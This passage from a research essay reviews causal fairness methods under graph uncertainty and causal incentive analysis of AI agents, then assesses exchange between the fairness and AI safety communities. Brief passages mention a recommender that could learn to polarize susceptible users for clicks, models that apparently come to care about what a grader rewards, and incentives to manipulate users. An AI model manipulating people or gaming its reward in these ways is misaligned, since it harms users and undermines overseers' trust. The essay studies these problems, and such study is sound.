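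In the example, a tolerance of 0.5 allows w to be one third. If a model leaves the background factors uncertain, the method also requires that the probability of the change exceeding ε be at most δ.

They tested this on the law school data, with two models from the original counterfactual fairness paper, and on the COMPAS data, with two models that differ in several arrows. Tightening the tolerance δ reduced accuracy, but on COMPAS even predictors with a small δ clearly beat a constant prediction. The causal models are needed only during training.

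Russell and colleagues reject averaging every model's fair predictor, weighted by how likely the model is. The average could be very unfair to someone under every model, and a regulator may want a limit on the worst case. But their own method requires a list of complete models, including their equations, and offers no guarantee if the true model isn't on the list.

### Hidden common causes

*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus et al., 2019) measures how unfair a supposedly fair predictor could be if the graph leaves out a common cause. The analyst first fits Model A, which has no hidden common causes, and builds a fair predictor from it. Model B lets the background factors of different variables be correlated. The analyst sets a "confounding budget", the strongest correlation she considers plausible, and finds the correlation within that limit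 that makes the predictor most unfair.

Suppose a college observes school resources Q = 2A + u and a test score T = Q + v, and wants to base its prediction on v, the part of the score that doesn't come from the school. The groups defined by A are equally large, and u and v each have a variance of 1. If u and v are independent, a regression of T on Q has a slope of 1, and the residual T − Q equals v, so a prediction based on it is fair.

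Now suppose that rich parents raise both u and v, so that the two have a correlation of ρ. The slope becomes 1 + ρ/2, because the regression credits the school with some of what the parents did. Switching a student to group 1 raises both Q and T by 2, so the leftover changes by

2 − 2(1 + ρ/2) = −ρ

With a budget of 0.3, the prediction could be unfair by up to 0.3 points. The average leftover now differs between the groups, which is a warning sign, but graders biased against one group would produce the same difference.

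Kilbertus and colleagues applied their method to the law school data and to a survey from Britain's National Health Service. Researchers have to set the budget by judgment, because nobody has measured the hidden cause. *Causal fairness under unobserved confounding* (2023) points out that their analysis covers only hidden causes shared by a person's features. The 2023 paper distinguishes more kinds of hidden cause and trains predictors to be fair despite them.

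### A partly known graph

Algorithms that infer a causal graph from data often leave the direction of some edges undetermined. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) sort the variables in such a graph into those that the sensitive attribute affects in every fully directed graph consistent with the data, those it affects in none, and those it affects in only some. Their Fair predictor uses only variables that the attribute affects in none of these graphs, while FairRelax also uses those it affects in only some.

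If nothing in the graph affects the sensitive attribute A, no variable is uncertain. Every line touching A must then point away from it. Suppose A → B, and a line without a direction joins B to C. There are two cases:

- If a line also joins A to C, it must point to C, so A affects C.
- If no line joins A to C, an arrow from C to B would make B a collider. Colliders of this kind leave a trace in the data, so the program would have found it. The arrow must therefore run from B to C, and A affects C through B.

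Repeating this argument along the graph shows which variables A affects, even if some arrows elsewhere are unknown. The condition is plausible for sex but fails for the two language groups, because the region where a child grows up affects which language the child speaks.

Zuo and colleagues tested the predictors on simulated data, where they knew the true graph, and on the math grades of 395 students, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They measured unfairness as the average change in the prediction when the attribute changes.

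| Predictor | Unfairness, simulated (10 variables) | Error, simulated | Unfairness, students | Error, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All variables | 0.288 | 0.621 | 0.761 | 3.490 |
| All except the sensitive attribute | 0.200 | 0.637 | 0.250 | 3.482 |
| FairRelax | 0.023 | 1.031 | 0 | 3.509 |
| Fair | 0 | 1.137 | 0 | 3.509 |

In the simulation, a predictor that used the true graph had an error of 1.065, so not knowing some of the arrows increased Fair's error relatively little. In the graph learned from the student data, sex affected only weekday drinking, weekend drinking, going out and study time, and excluding these barely changed the error. The finding of zero unfairness in the student data depends on the learned graph being right, because Zuo and colleagues used that graph both to choose the inputs and to judge the result. The method also assumes that there are no hidden common causes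 and that the data are not a selected sample, so the university with records only of its applicants could not use it.

### What designers know

Everitt and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that their tests also require a known graph, but argue that many of its arrows follow from how designers build the agent and its objective. For the less certain parts, Everitt and colleagues (2019) suggest repeating the analysis on several possible graphs, which is easy because the tests need no equations. A developer unsure whether gender affects the school could run the response incentive test with and without that arrow. Race would fail on both graphs, and gender only on the graph with the arrow. An attribute is safe only if it passes in every plausible graph, and Fair chooses its inputs by the same logic.

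An agent may itself be uncertain about how the world works. Everitt and colleagues (2019) represent this by adding a node Θ that determines the unknown relationship and that the agent can't observe. Suppose angry posts polarize half of a recommender's users, who then click 8 times each, while the other half stay mild and click 4 times. Everyone clicks 5 times on calm posts. A recommender that can't tell the users apart shows everyone angry posts and averages 6 clicks. If it could observe Θ, it would show calm posts to the users who stay mild, raising the average to 6.5. Θ therefore has value of information, and a recommender that serves the same people repeatedly could get more clicks by experimenting to find out who is easy to polarize.

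Adding Θ doesn't help a designer who has the graph wrong. If she forgets that posts can change opinions, adding Θ elsewhere in the graph won't reveal the mistake.

### Finding agents by experiment

Drawing a causal influence diagram also means deciding what the agent is. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose settling this by experiment. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if changing the effects of its actions would change its policy. A rock blocking a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

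In one example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75 percent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time and on the left otherwise. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If researchers usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse could learn this, the mouse would start going left.

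An ordinary causal model can't represent this, because an intervention on one variable leaves all the other equations unchanged. Kenton and colleagues add a "mechanism" node for each variable, which stands for the variable's equation, and let mechanisms affect each other. The method then works as follows:

1. Change one mechanism at a time, let the system learn, and record which other mechanisms change. The mouse's rule for choosing a direction responds to both the ice and the cheese.
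2. Find the goal by cutting a variable's effects on everything else and checking whether the system still adapts. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would stop caring about the ice. It would still respond to changes in how it gets cheese, so getting cheese is the utility.
3. Draw the variable that adapts as a decision and the goal as a utility.

Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether one includes the process that created it. A thermostat won't adapt if somebody rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Similarly, a policy produced by reinforcement learning usually stays the same when its environment changes, but training in the changed environment would produce a different one. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished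 policy.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that their algorithm finds an agent in a model of the mouse with mechanism nodes but not in essentially the same model without them. The algorithm also assumes that some variables in the model represent utilities, so it can't find a goal that the analyst left out. The paper instead proposes a continuous measure of goal-directedness, based on how well one can predict a system's behavior by assuming that it pursues a given goal.

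### What competence reveals about an agent's causal model

When analysts don't know the causal graph, a capable agent may have learned it. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that performs well across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, however it was trained.

An agent's choices reveal probabilities. Suppose the mouse can either take a guaranteed reward or try to go right and receive a reward of 1 if it gets there. If its chance of getting there is 0.75, a mouse that always chooses well will switch to the guaranteed reward once that reward exceeds 0.75. An observer who varies the guaranteed reward and watches the mouse can work out how slippery the ice is. With enough variations of this kind, the observer can reconstruct the causal model.

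*General agents contain world models* (2025) reaches a similar result for agents that can achieve many different goals, and gives an algorithm for extracting the model from the agent's behavior. The paper makes an exception for agents that care only about the immediate outcome of their actions, because they can act optimally without knowing how actions change the state of the world. A recommender trained only on the next click, for example, could be optimal without modeling how posts change its users. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves further theorems about what an agent must know to make robust decisions under uncertainty.

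These theorems don't yet give an auditor a practical way to find the graph. They require the agent to perform well under many changes, but a hiring model trained on one company's records may rely on correlations that fail elsewhere. Even a correct causal model wouldn't determine which paths are fair.

### Can anyone switch a person's race?

Adding arrows or hidden causes can't fix a graph whose nodes don't make sense. In *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex, as a social category, isn't separate from the features that a causal graph shows as its effects. In the Berkeley graph, an arrow runs from gender to choice of department, but expectations about what women study may be part of what it means to be a woman in that society. If so, the relation isn't causal but more like that between scoring more goals and winning a soccer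 match, where nobody can change who won while holding the goals fixed.

The objection threatens path-specific effects in particular, since these require changing gender while the department stays the same.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask researchers to state what they take race to be and how they evaluate counterfactual claims. Researchers can evaluate these claims with a causal model or, following an approach from philosophy, by considering the possible world most similar to ours in which the person's race is different. The two methods can give different answers. In the first school example, the predictor Ŷ = Q is unfair under the causal model because switching a student's group changes the school's resources. If the student attends the same school in the most similar world, the prediction stays the same and the predictor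 looks fair.

Defenders of causal methods have several replies, most of them older than these two papers:

- **Explicit assumptions:** Loftus and colleagues argue that causal models make the assumptions behind ideas of fairness explicit. This makes it easier to challenge a wrong arrow, but drawing race as a single node can hide the disagreement about what race is.
- **Perceived race:** James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011 to study the effect of a decision maker's perception of race, which an experimenter can change by putting a different name on a résumé. This makes sense of direct discrimination. It doesn't help with effects that came earlier, such as the unequal schooling in the Griggs case.
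- **Components of race:** Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested in 2016 that researchers treat race as a bundle of elements, such as skin color, dialect and neighborhood, some of which can change. Somebody still has to decide which elements matter.

In 1995, Heckerman and Shachter questioned what it means to intervene on somebody's sex and similarly proposed representing the possible interventions with explicit decision nodes. A graph of a résumé experiment would then have a node for the choice of name rather than the applicant's sex.

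Some fairness methods depend less than others on whether a person's other features are effects of race or part of it. A predictor can be restricted to inputs unrelated to race in either case. But the predictor Q − 2A requires a number for the effect of race on school resources, and no such number exists if race and schooling aren't separate things.

### Does a trained network have a utility?

A designer can edit a reward function, retrain the system and see what changes, so an arrow from the reward function to the resulting policy has a clear causal meaning. It's less clear what a utility node for the trained network would represent. The o3 experiments suggest that some models come to care about what a grader rewards, but the same method didn't find this in Olmo 3, so researchers can't assume that the utility node should be the training reward.

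Another option is to infer the utility from behavior. *General agents contain world models* discusses a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which shows that if an agent's choices satisfy certain axioms, the agent acts as if it were maximizing expected utility under some set of beliefs and some utility function. But a utility defined this way summarizes the agent's choices rather than causing them. Changing it while holding the choices fixed would make as little sense as changing the winner of a match while holding the score fixed. This is close to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection.

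The problem is easier to study in neural networks, because researchers can retrain a network in a changed environment but cannot intervene on a person's race. They can also describe the change to a language model. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because people adapt when told about new consequences. A language model with frozen weights that changes its plan after reading about a new rule would seem to pass the same test. Whether the model counts as an agent would then depend on whether the experimenter described the change in the prompt, so the boundary of the agent remains partly a modeling choice.

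### Little borrowing so far

Neither field seems to have adopted the other's methods for handling uncertainty about the graph. The 2019 paper on causal influence diagrams also recommends checking several graphs, but it doesn't cite *When Worlds Collide*, which itself cites no work on AI safety. Kenton and colleagues take some of their tools from Bareinboim's work on interventions, but they don't use the fairness methods for hidden causes or partly known graphs.

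In the Berkeley example, an outsider may be unable to tell whether a university uses department choice to fill its departments or to admit fewer women. The experiments in *Discovering Agents* suggest a way to find out. Suppose men and women swapped department preferences, while the number and qualifications of applicants to each department stayed the same. A university that only wanted to fill its departments would keep the same number of places in each, but one that wanted fewer women would move places away from the departments women now preferred. Nobody can run this experiment on a real university, but an auditor could try it on an admissions algorithm by retraining it on altered applications.

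## Evidence of exchange between the two research communities

Neither field borrowed the other's methods for dealing with an uncertain causal graph. It is harder to tell whether they borrowed anything else, because researchers who learned from Pearl can write similar papers without reading each other's work. For example, Nabi and Shpitser's work on unfair paths and Farquhar's work on delicate states use the same definition of a path-specific effect, but each team could have taken it directly from Pearl's 2001 paper.

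If ideas did pass between the fields, they should have left traces that separate work with the same tools would rarely leave. Four are worth looking for:

- **Joint authorship:** people from both fields write a paper together.
- **Use of results:** researchers in one field need a definition, theorem or method from the other for their own proofs or experiments.
- **Citation in both directions:** each field cites the other. This is weaker evidence, since a sentence about related work costs little.
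- **A change of subject:** researchers take up a question because of work in the other field.

Acknowledgments can show who was in contact and when, but not what difference the contact made.

### Fairness in the incentive papers

In the first paper on causal influence diagrams, Everitt and colleagues (2019) applied their tests to one problem from fairness, the Berkeley admissions case, and one from safety, the incentives of question-answering systems. They explained the approach of only one of the causal fairness works they cited, Chiappa's, and presented their own test as an alternative to it. They also thanked her for her help.

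In 2019, fairness was an application, and removing it would not have changed the theorems. By 2021, it had become part of the theory. Everitt and colleagues (2021) open with two problems that they return to throughout the paper, the first of which is the grade prediction example. Their theorem on response incentives uses Kusner's definition of counterfactual fairness, so they needed a definition from fairness research to state it.

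They also compared their approach with Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser's work on fair policies, which assumes that the decision maker remembers all past events. They left a path-specific version of their incentive test to future work. They thanked Chiappa again, along with Carolyn Ashurst.

Ashurst and Chiappa then joined Carey and Everitt to write the 2022 paper on unfairness that training adds. The paper is the strongest evidence of exchange because it combines measures and examples from fairness research with the incentive researchers' proofs and software.

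They also addressed the question that the 2021 paper had left for later work, proving that a graph can force every optimal predictor to add an effect along a chosen set of paths if and only if one of those paths runs from the sensitive attribute through a useful input to the prediction. In the résumé example, the path from gender through degree to the score is such a path.

The proof follows the one for widened gaps. The theorem covers only predictors, whereas the 2021 results cover any single decision. Ashurst and colleagues left open whether a loss such as squared error would make the condition stricter.

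The exchange was mostly about method. Ashurst and colleagues cite 45 works, of which two come from the incentive researchers (the 2021 paper and the PyCID paper) and none is about the dangers of advanced AI. A fairness researcher could use everything in their paper without having a view on AI safety.

### Path-specific objectives without path-specific fairness

At the same conference, AAAI 2022, Farquhar and colleagues presented an objective designed to give agents no incentive to manipulate people. Carey and Everitt also co-wrote this paper. It cites no work on fairness, although several fairness researchers had spent years removing causal effects along forbidden paths. Neither Chiappa nor Ashurst is among the ten people Farquhar and colleagues thank.

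The safety paper takes its mathematics from Pearl's 2001 paper and the 2005 proof by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl. Its example of choosing a policy by its path-specific effects is a 2018 medical paper, listed in the references under "Razieh, N.; Kanki, P.; and Shpitser, I." The first name appears to be Razieh Nabi with her names reversed. The safety paper therefore seems to cite Nabi and Shpitser, who wrote "Fair Inference on Outcomes", but for their work on medicine.

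Despite the missing citations, safety researchers may have absorbed the idea from fairness research and not thought to credit it. Everitt had described Chiappa's labeled paths in 2019, and he and Carey had cited Nabi and Shpitser in 2021. But safety researchers also had their own source in Taylor's 2016 post about the shutdown button, which Farquhar and colleagues do credit and which is older than any of the main causal fairness papers. The safety researchers seem more likely to have developed the idea independently than to have borrowed it without credit.

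### Who cites whom

Safety papers cite fairness papers more often than the reverse. This is partly because the five main fairness papers were all in circulation before the first paper on causal influence diagrams, so they couldn't have cited it.

The two early exceptions are passing mentions by Miller and colleagues and by Creager and colleagues. Carey and colleagues (2020) cited Miller and colleagues in turn, crediting them in a footnote with the argument that inferring incentives requires causal assumptions. These references show only that the two communities cited each other.

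Most early users of the incentive tests were working on safety. In 2020 Carey and colleagues wrote that the 2019 tests had been "used in fairness and AI safety analyses", but the only fairness analysis among the four works they cited was in the 2019 paper itself. The applications that Everitt and colleagues listed in 2021 were value learning, interruptibility, conservatism, models of proposed safety frameworks and reward tampering.

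Later fairness work is a better test of exchange between the two communities, and the clearest case is evidence against it. Plecko and Bareinboim's 2024 paper on cutoffs doesn't cite the 2022 paper by Ashurst and colleagues, who had cited earlier papers by both men and credited Zhang and Bareinboim with the first thorough account of how the causes of an outcome relate to the causes of a prediction.

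Something similar happened with value of information, where Bareinboim and his co-authors reached the completeness result independently although Everitt's preprint was already online.

These few reference lists don't cover everyone who has cited the incentive papers, so a fairness researcher may have used the tests.

### The working group after 2022

The Causal Incentives Working Group, which Everitt and Carey founded, says it aims to design "safe and fair AI algorithms". In April 2025, its publication list had 20 papers. One of these, the 2022 paper, is about fairness, and three others, the incentive papers of 2019, 2020 and 2021, each have a section on it. The eight papers dated 2023 or 2024 are about other topics, including deception, intention, human control, decision theory and games between several agents. The group recommends background reading on causality and on the safety of advanced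 AI, but none on fairness.

The group still taught fairness. In a July 2023 tutorial, Carey and colleagues made it the first application after the introduction to causal models. Carey's slides cover demographic parity, counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness, and then how an auditor could judge a training procedure before there is a finished model to examine. The next part, which Carey also taught, covers the manipulation of users' preferences and path-specific objectives. Students would have learned about unfair paths shortly before forbidden paths to reward, but the slides on objectives credit only work on safety and recommender systems.

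There is little evidence that fairness research permanently changed what the group studied. It did lead the group to ask and answer a question it might not otherwise have considered, about effects along particular paths. After that, the group seems to have used fairness as a worked example for its theory and to have been more interested in agents. Carey is a partial exception, since his 2024 thesis still compares specifications for fair AI with specifications for controllable AI.

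The 2022 paper introduced a new question to fairness research, namely what a training procedure pushes every optimal predictor to do. Plecko and Bareinboim later studied a similar question, apparently independently.

### The wider divide between safety and ethics

Fairness research is part of AI ethics, a broader field whose members mostly work apart from safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure this separation. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms and that a language model judged relevant.

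Of the papers Roytburg and Miller studied, about 45 percent had only safety terms, 46 percent only ethics terms and 9 percent both. They labeled authors as safety or ethics by the terms in their papers, dropped anyone with a single paper, and linked people who had written together. They report that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between two people with the same label, compared with about half if the same people had paired up at random. A chain of at most five collaborations connected 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5 percent when they shuffled the labels at random.

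The 83.1 percent figure probably overstates the separation, because the labels and the links come from the same 6,442 papers. Someone who has written only pure safety papers can't have co-written any of them with someone who has written only pure ethics papers, since a joint paper would have to be both. Every collaboration across the divide must therefore involve an author with a mixed record, and 51 percent of the authors in the network have one.

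Roytburg and Miller apparently assigned each author with papers in both fields to one side or the other. They report that safety researchers kept 73.5 percent of their collaborations within their own field and ethics researchers kept 68.2 percent, which gives exactly 83.1 percent overall if the network has only two groups. Co-authors share papers and so tend to share labels, which would make the fields look somewhat separate even if they cooperated freely. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this, because it also breaks the link between authors' labels and their papers.

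Their other main claim is that a few people connect the two fields. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers and counted how many pass through the best-connected authors.

| Share of chains that pass through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

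The published abstract of Roytburg and Miller (2026) still attributes more than 85 percent of the bridging connections to 5 percent of *papers*, but these results are for authors. The concentration has little to do with safety and ethics. When the safety and ethics labels are assigned at random, the top 5 percent of authors still carry 86.4 percent of these connections, so most of the effect comes from prolific authors, who would hold almost any research network together. Removing the 100 best-connected authors reduces the top 1 percent's share to zero, which Roytburg and Miller call fragility, but the same happens in both randomized networks.

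Their method also can't detect the kind of exchange that took place between the incentive papers and causal fairness research. They measured co-authorship instead of citations because they consider citations a noisy sign of influence. They acknowledge that this measures social and institutional separation, which is compatible with people reading each other's work. Their data start in 2020, after the first causal fairness papers and the first paper on causal influence diagrams. The 2022 joint paper appeared at one of their twelve conferences, but its abstract is about unfairness and doesn't mention agents or safety. A keyword search could easily classify it as pure ethics, although much of its method came from safety researchers.

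The causal papers are consistent with a link between the two communities that depends on very few people. Everitt is an author of all four of the working group's papers that deal with fairness, and Carey is an author of three.

Roytburg and Miller trace the divide to two complaints. Ethics researchers object that concern about speculative catastrophes diverts money and attention from people AI already harms. Engineers object that calls for justice are often too vague to build into a system. The second complaint hardly applies to causal fairness, which is stated in equations. This may be why safety researchers found it easier to use than most work on AI ethics.

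Fairness and safety researchers disagree about which harms should get priority for funding, and causal graphs are unlikely to settle that dispute. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, note that tensions between the two fields have increasingly surfaced in AI governance too. Kasirzadeh has worked on both sides and co-wrote a 2021 critique of how fairness researchers use counterfactuals.

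### Colleagues or a common language?

A simpler explanation for the joint paper is that Chiappa and Everitt both worked at DeepMind. People at the same company meet, read each other's drafts and sometimes write together, whatever mathematics they use. If this fully explained the paper, the causal formalism would have played little part in it. The cases in this literature allow a rough comparison of the two explanations.

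| Researchers | Colleagues? | Same causal tools? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiappa and Everitt, 2022 | Yes | Yes | A joint paper with new theorems |
| Chiappa and Farquhar, 2022 | Yes | Yes | No citation |
| Jiang and Everitt, 2019 | Yes | No | Thanks for comments or discussion |
| Kusner and Everitt, 2021 | No | Yes | A safety theorem about a fairness definition |
| Miller and Everitt, 2019–2020 | No | Yes | Brief citations in both directions |
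| Bareinboim and Everitt, 2020 | No | Yes | The same theorem, proved separately |
| Bareinboim and Ashurst, 2022–2024 | No | Yes | Similar examples, cited in one direction |

Working for the same company did not guarantee that researchers in the two communities exchanged results. Jiang and Chiappa's 2019 paper on feedback loops did not use causal graphs, and neither it nor the incentive papers used the other's results. Bareinboim's cases show that sharing tools did not guarantee exchange either.

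The Kusner case is the best evidence that the shared formalism helped the exchange. Safety researchers could take the definition of counterfactual fairness directly from the published paper because it was already written in the notation they used for agents. They could not have done this with a definition of fairness from moral philosophy. Joint work, however, happened only where two of the authors were colleagues.

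A shared employer doesn't fully explain the joint paper, since Ashurst was at the Turing Institute and Carey at Oxford. Nor does funding explain why only one of the two 2022 papers engaged with fairness research, because the same Leverhulme Trust grant supported both. In 2023 the working group had 13 members at seven institutions, and only two of those members were at Google DeepMind. The member list didn't include Chiappa, Ashurst, or anyone from Kusner's, Shpitser's or Bareinboim's teams. The formalism attracted people from several universities who were interested in agents, but not the fairness researchers who used it most.

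The two explanations are probably connected, so seven cases can't separate them cleanly. Everitt had many colleagues at DeepMind, and one reason to show Chiappa a draft about causal graphs is that she was using them herself.
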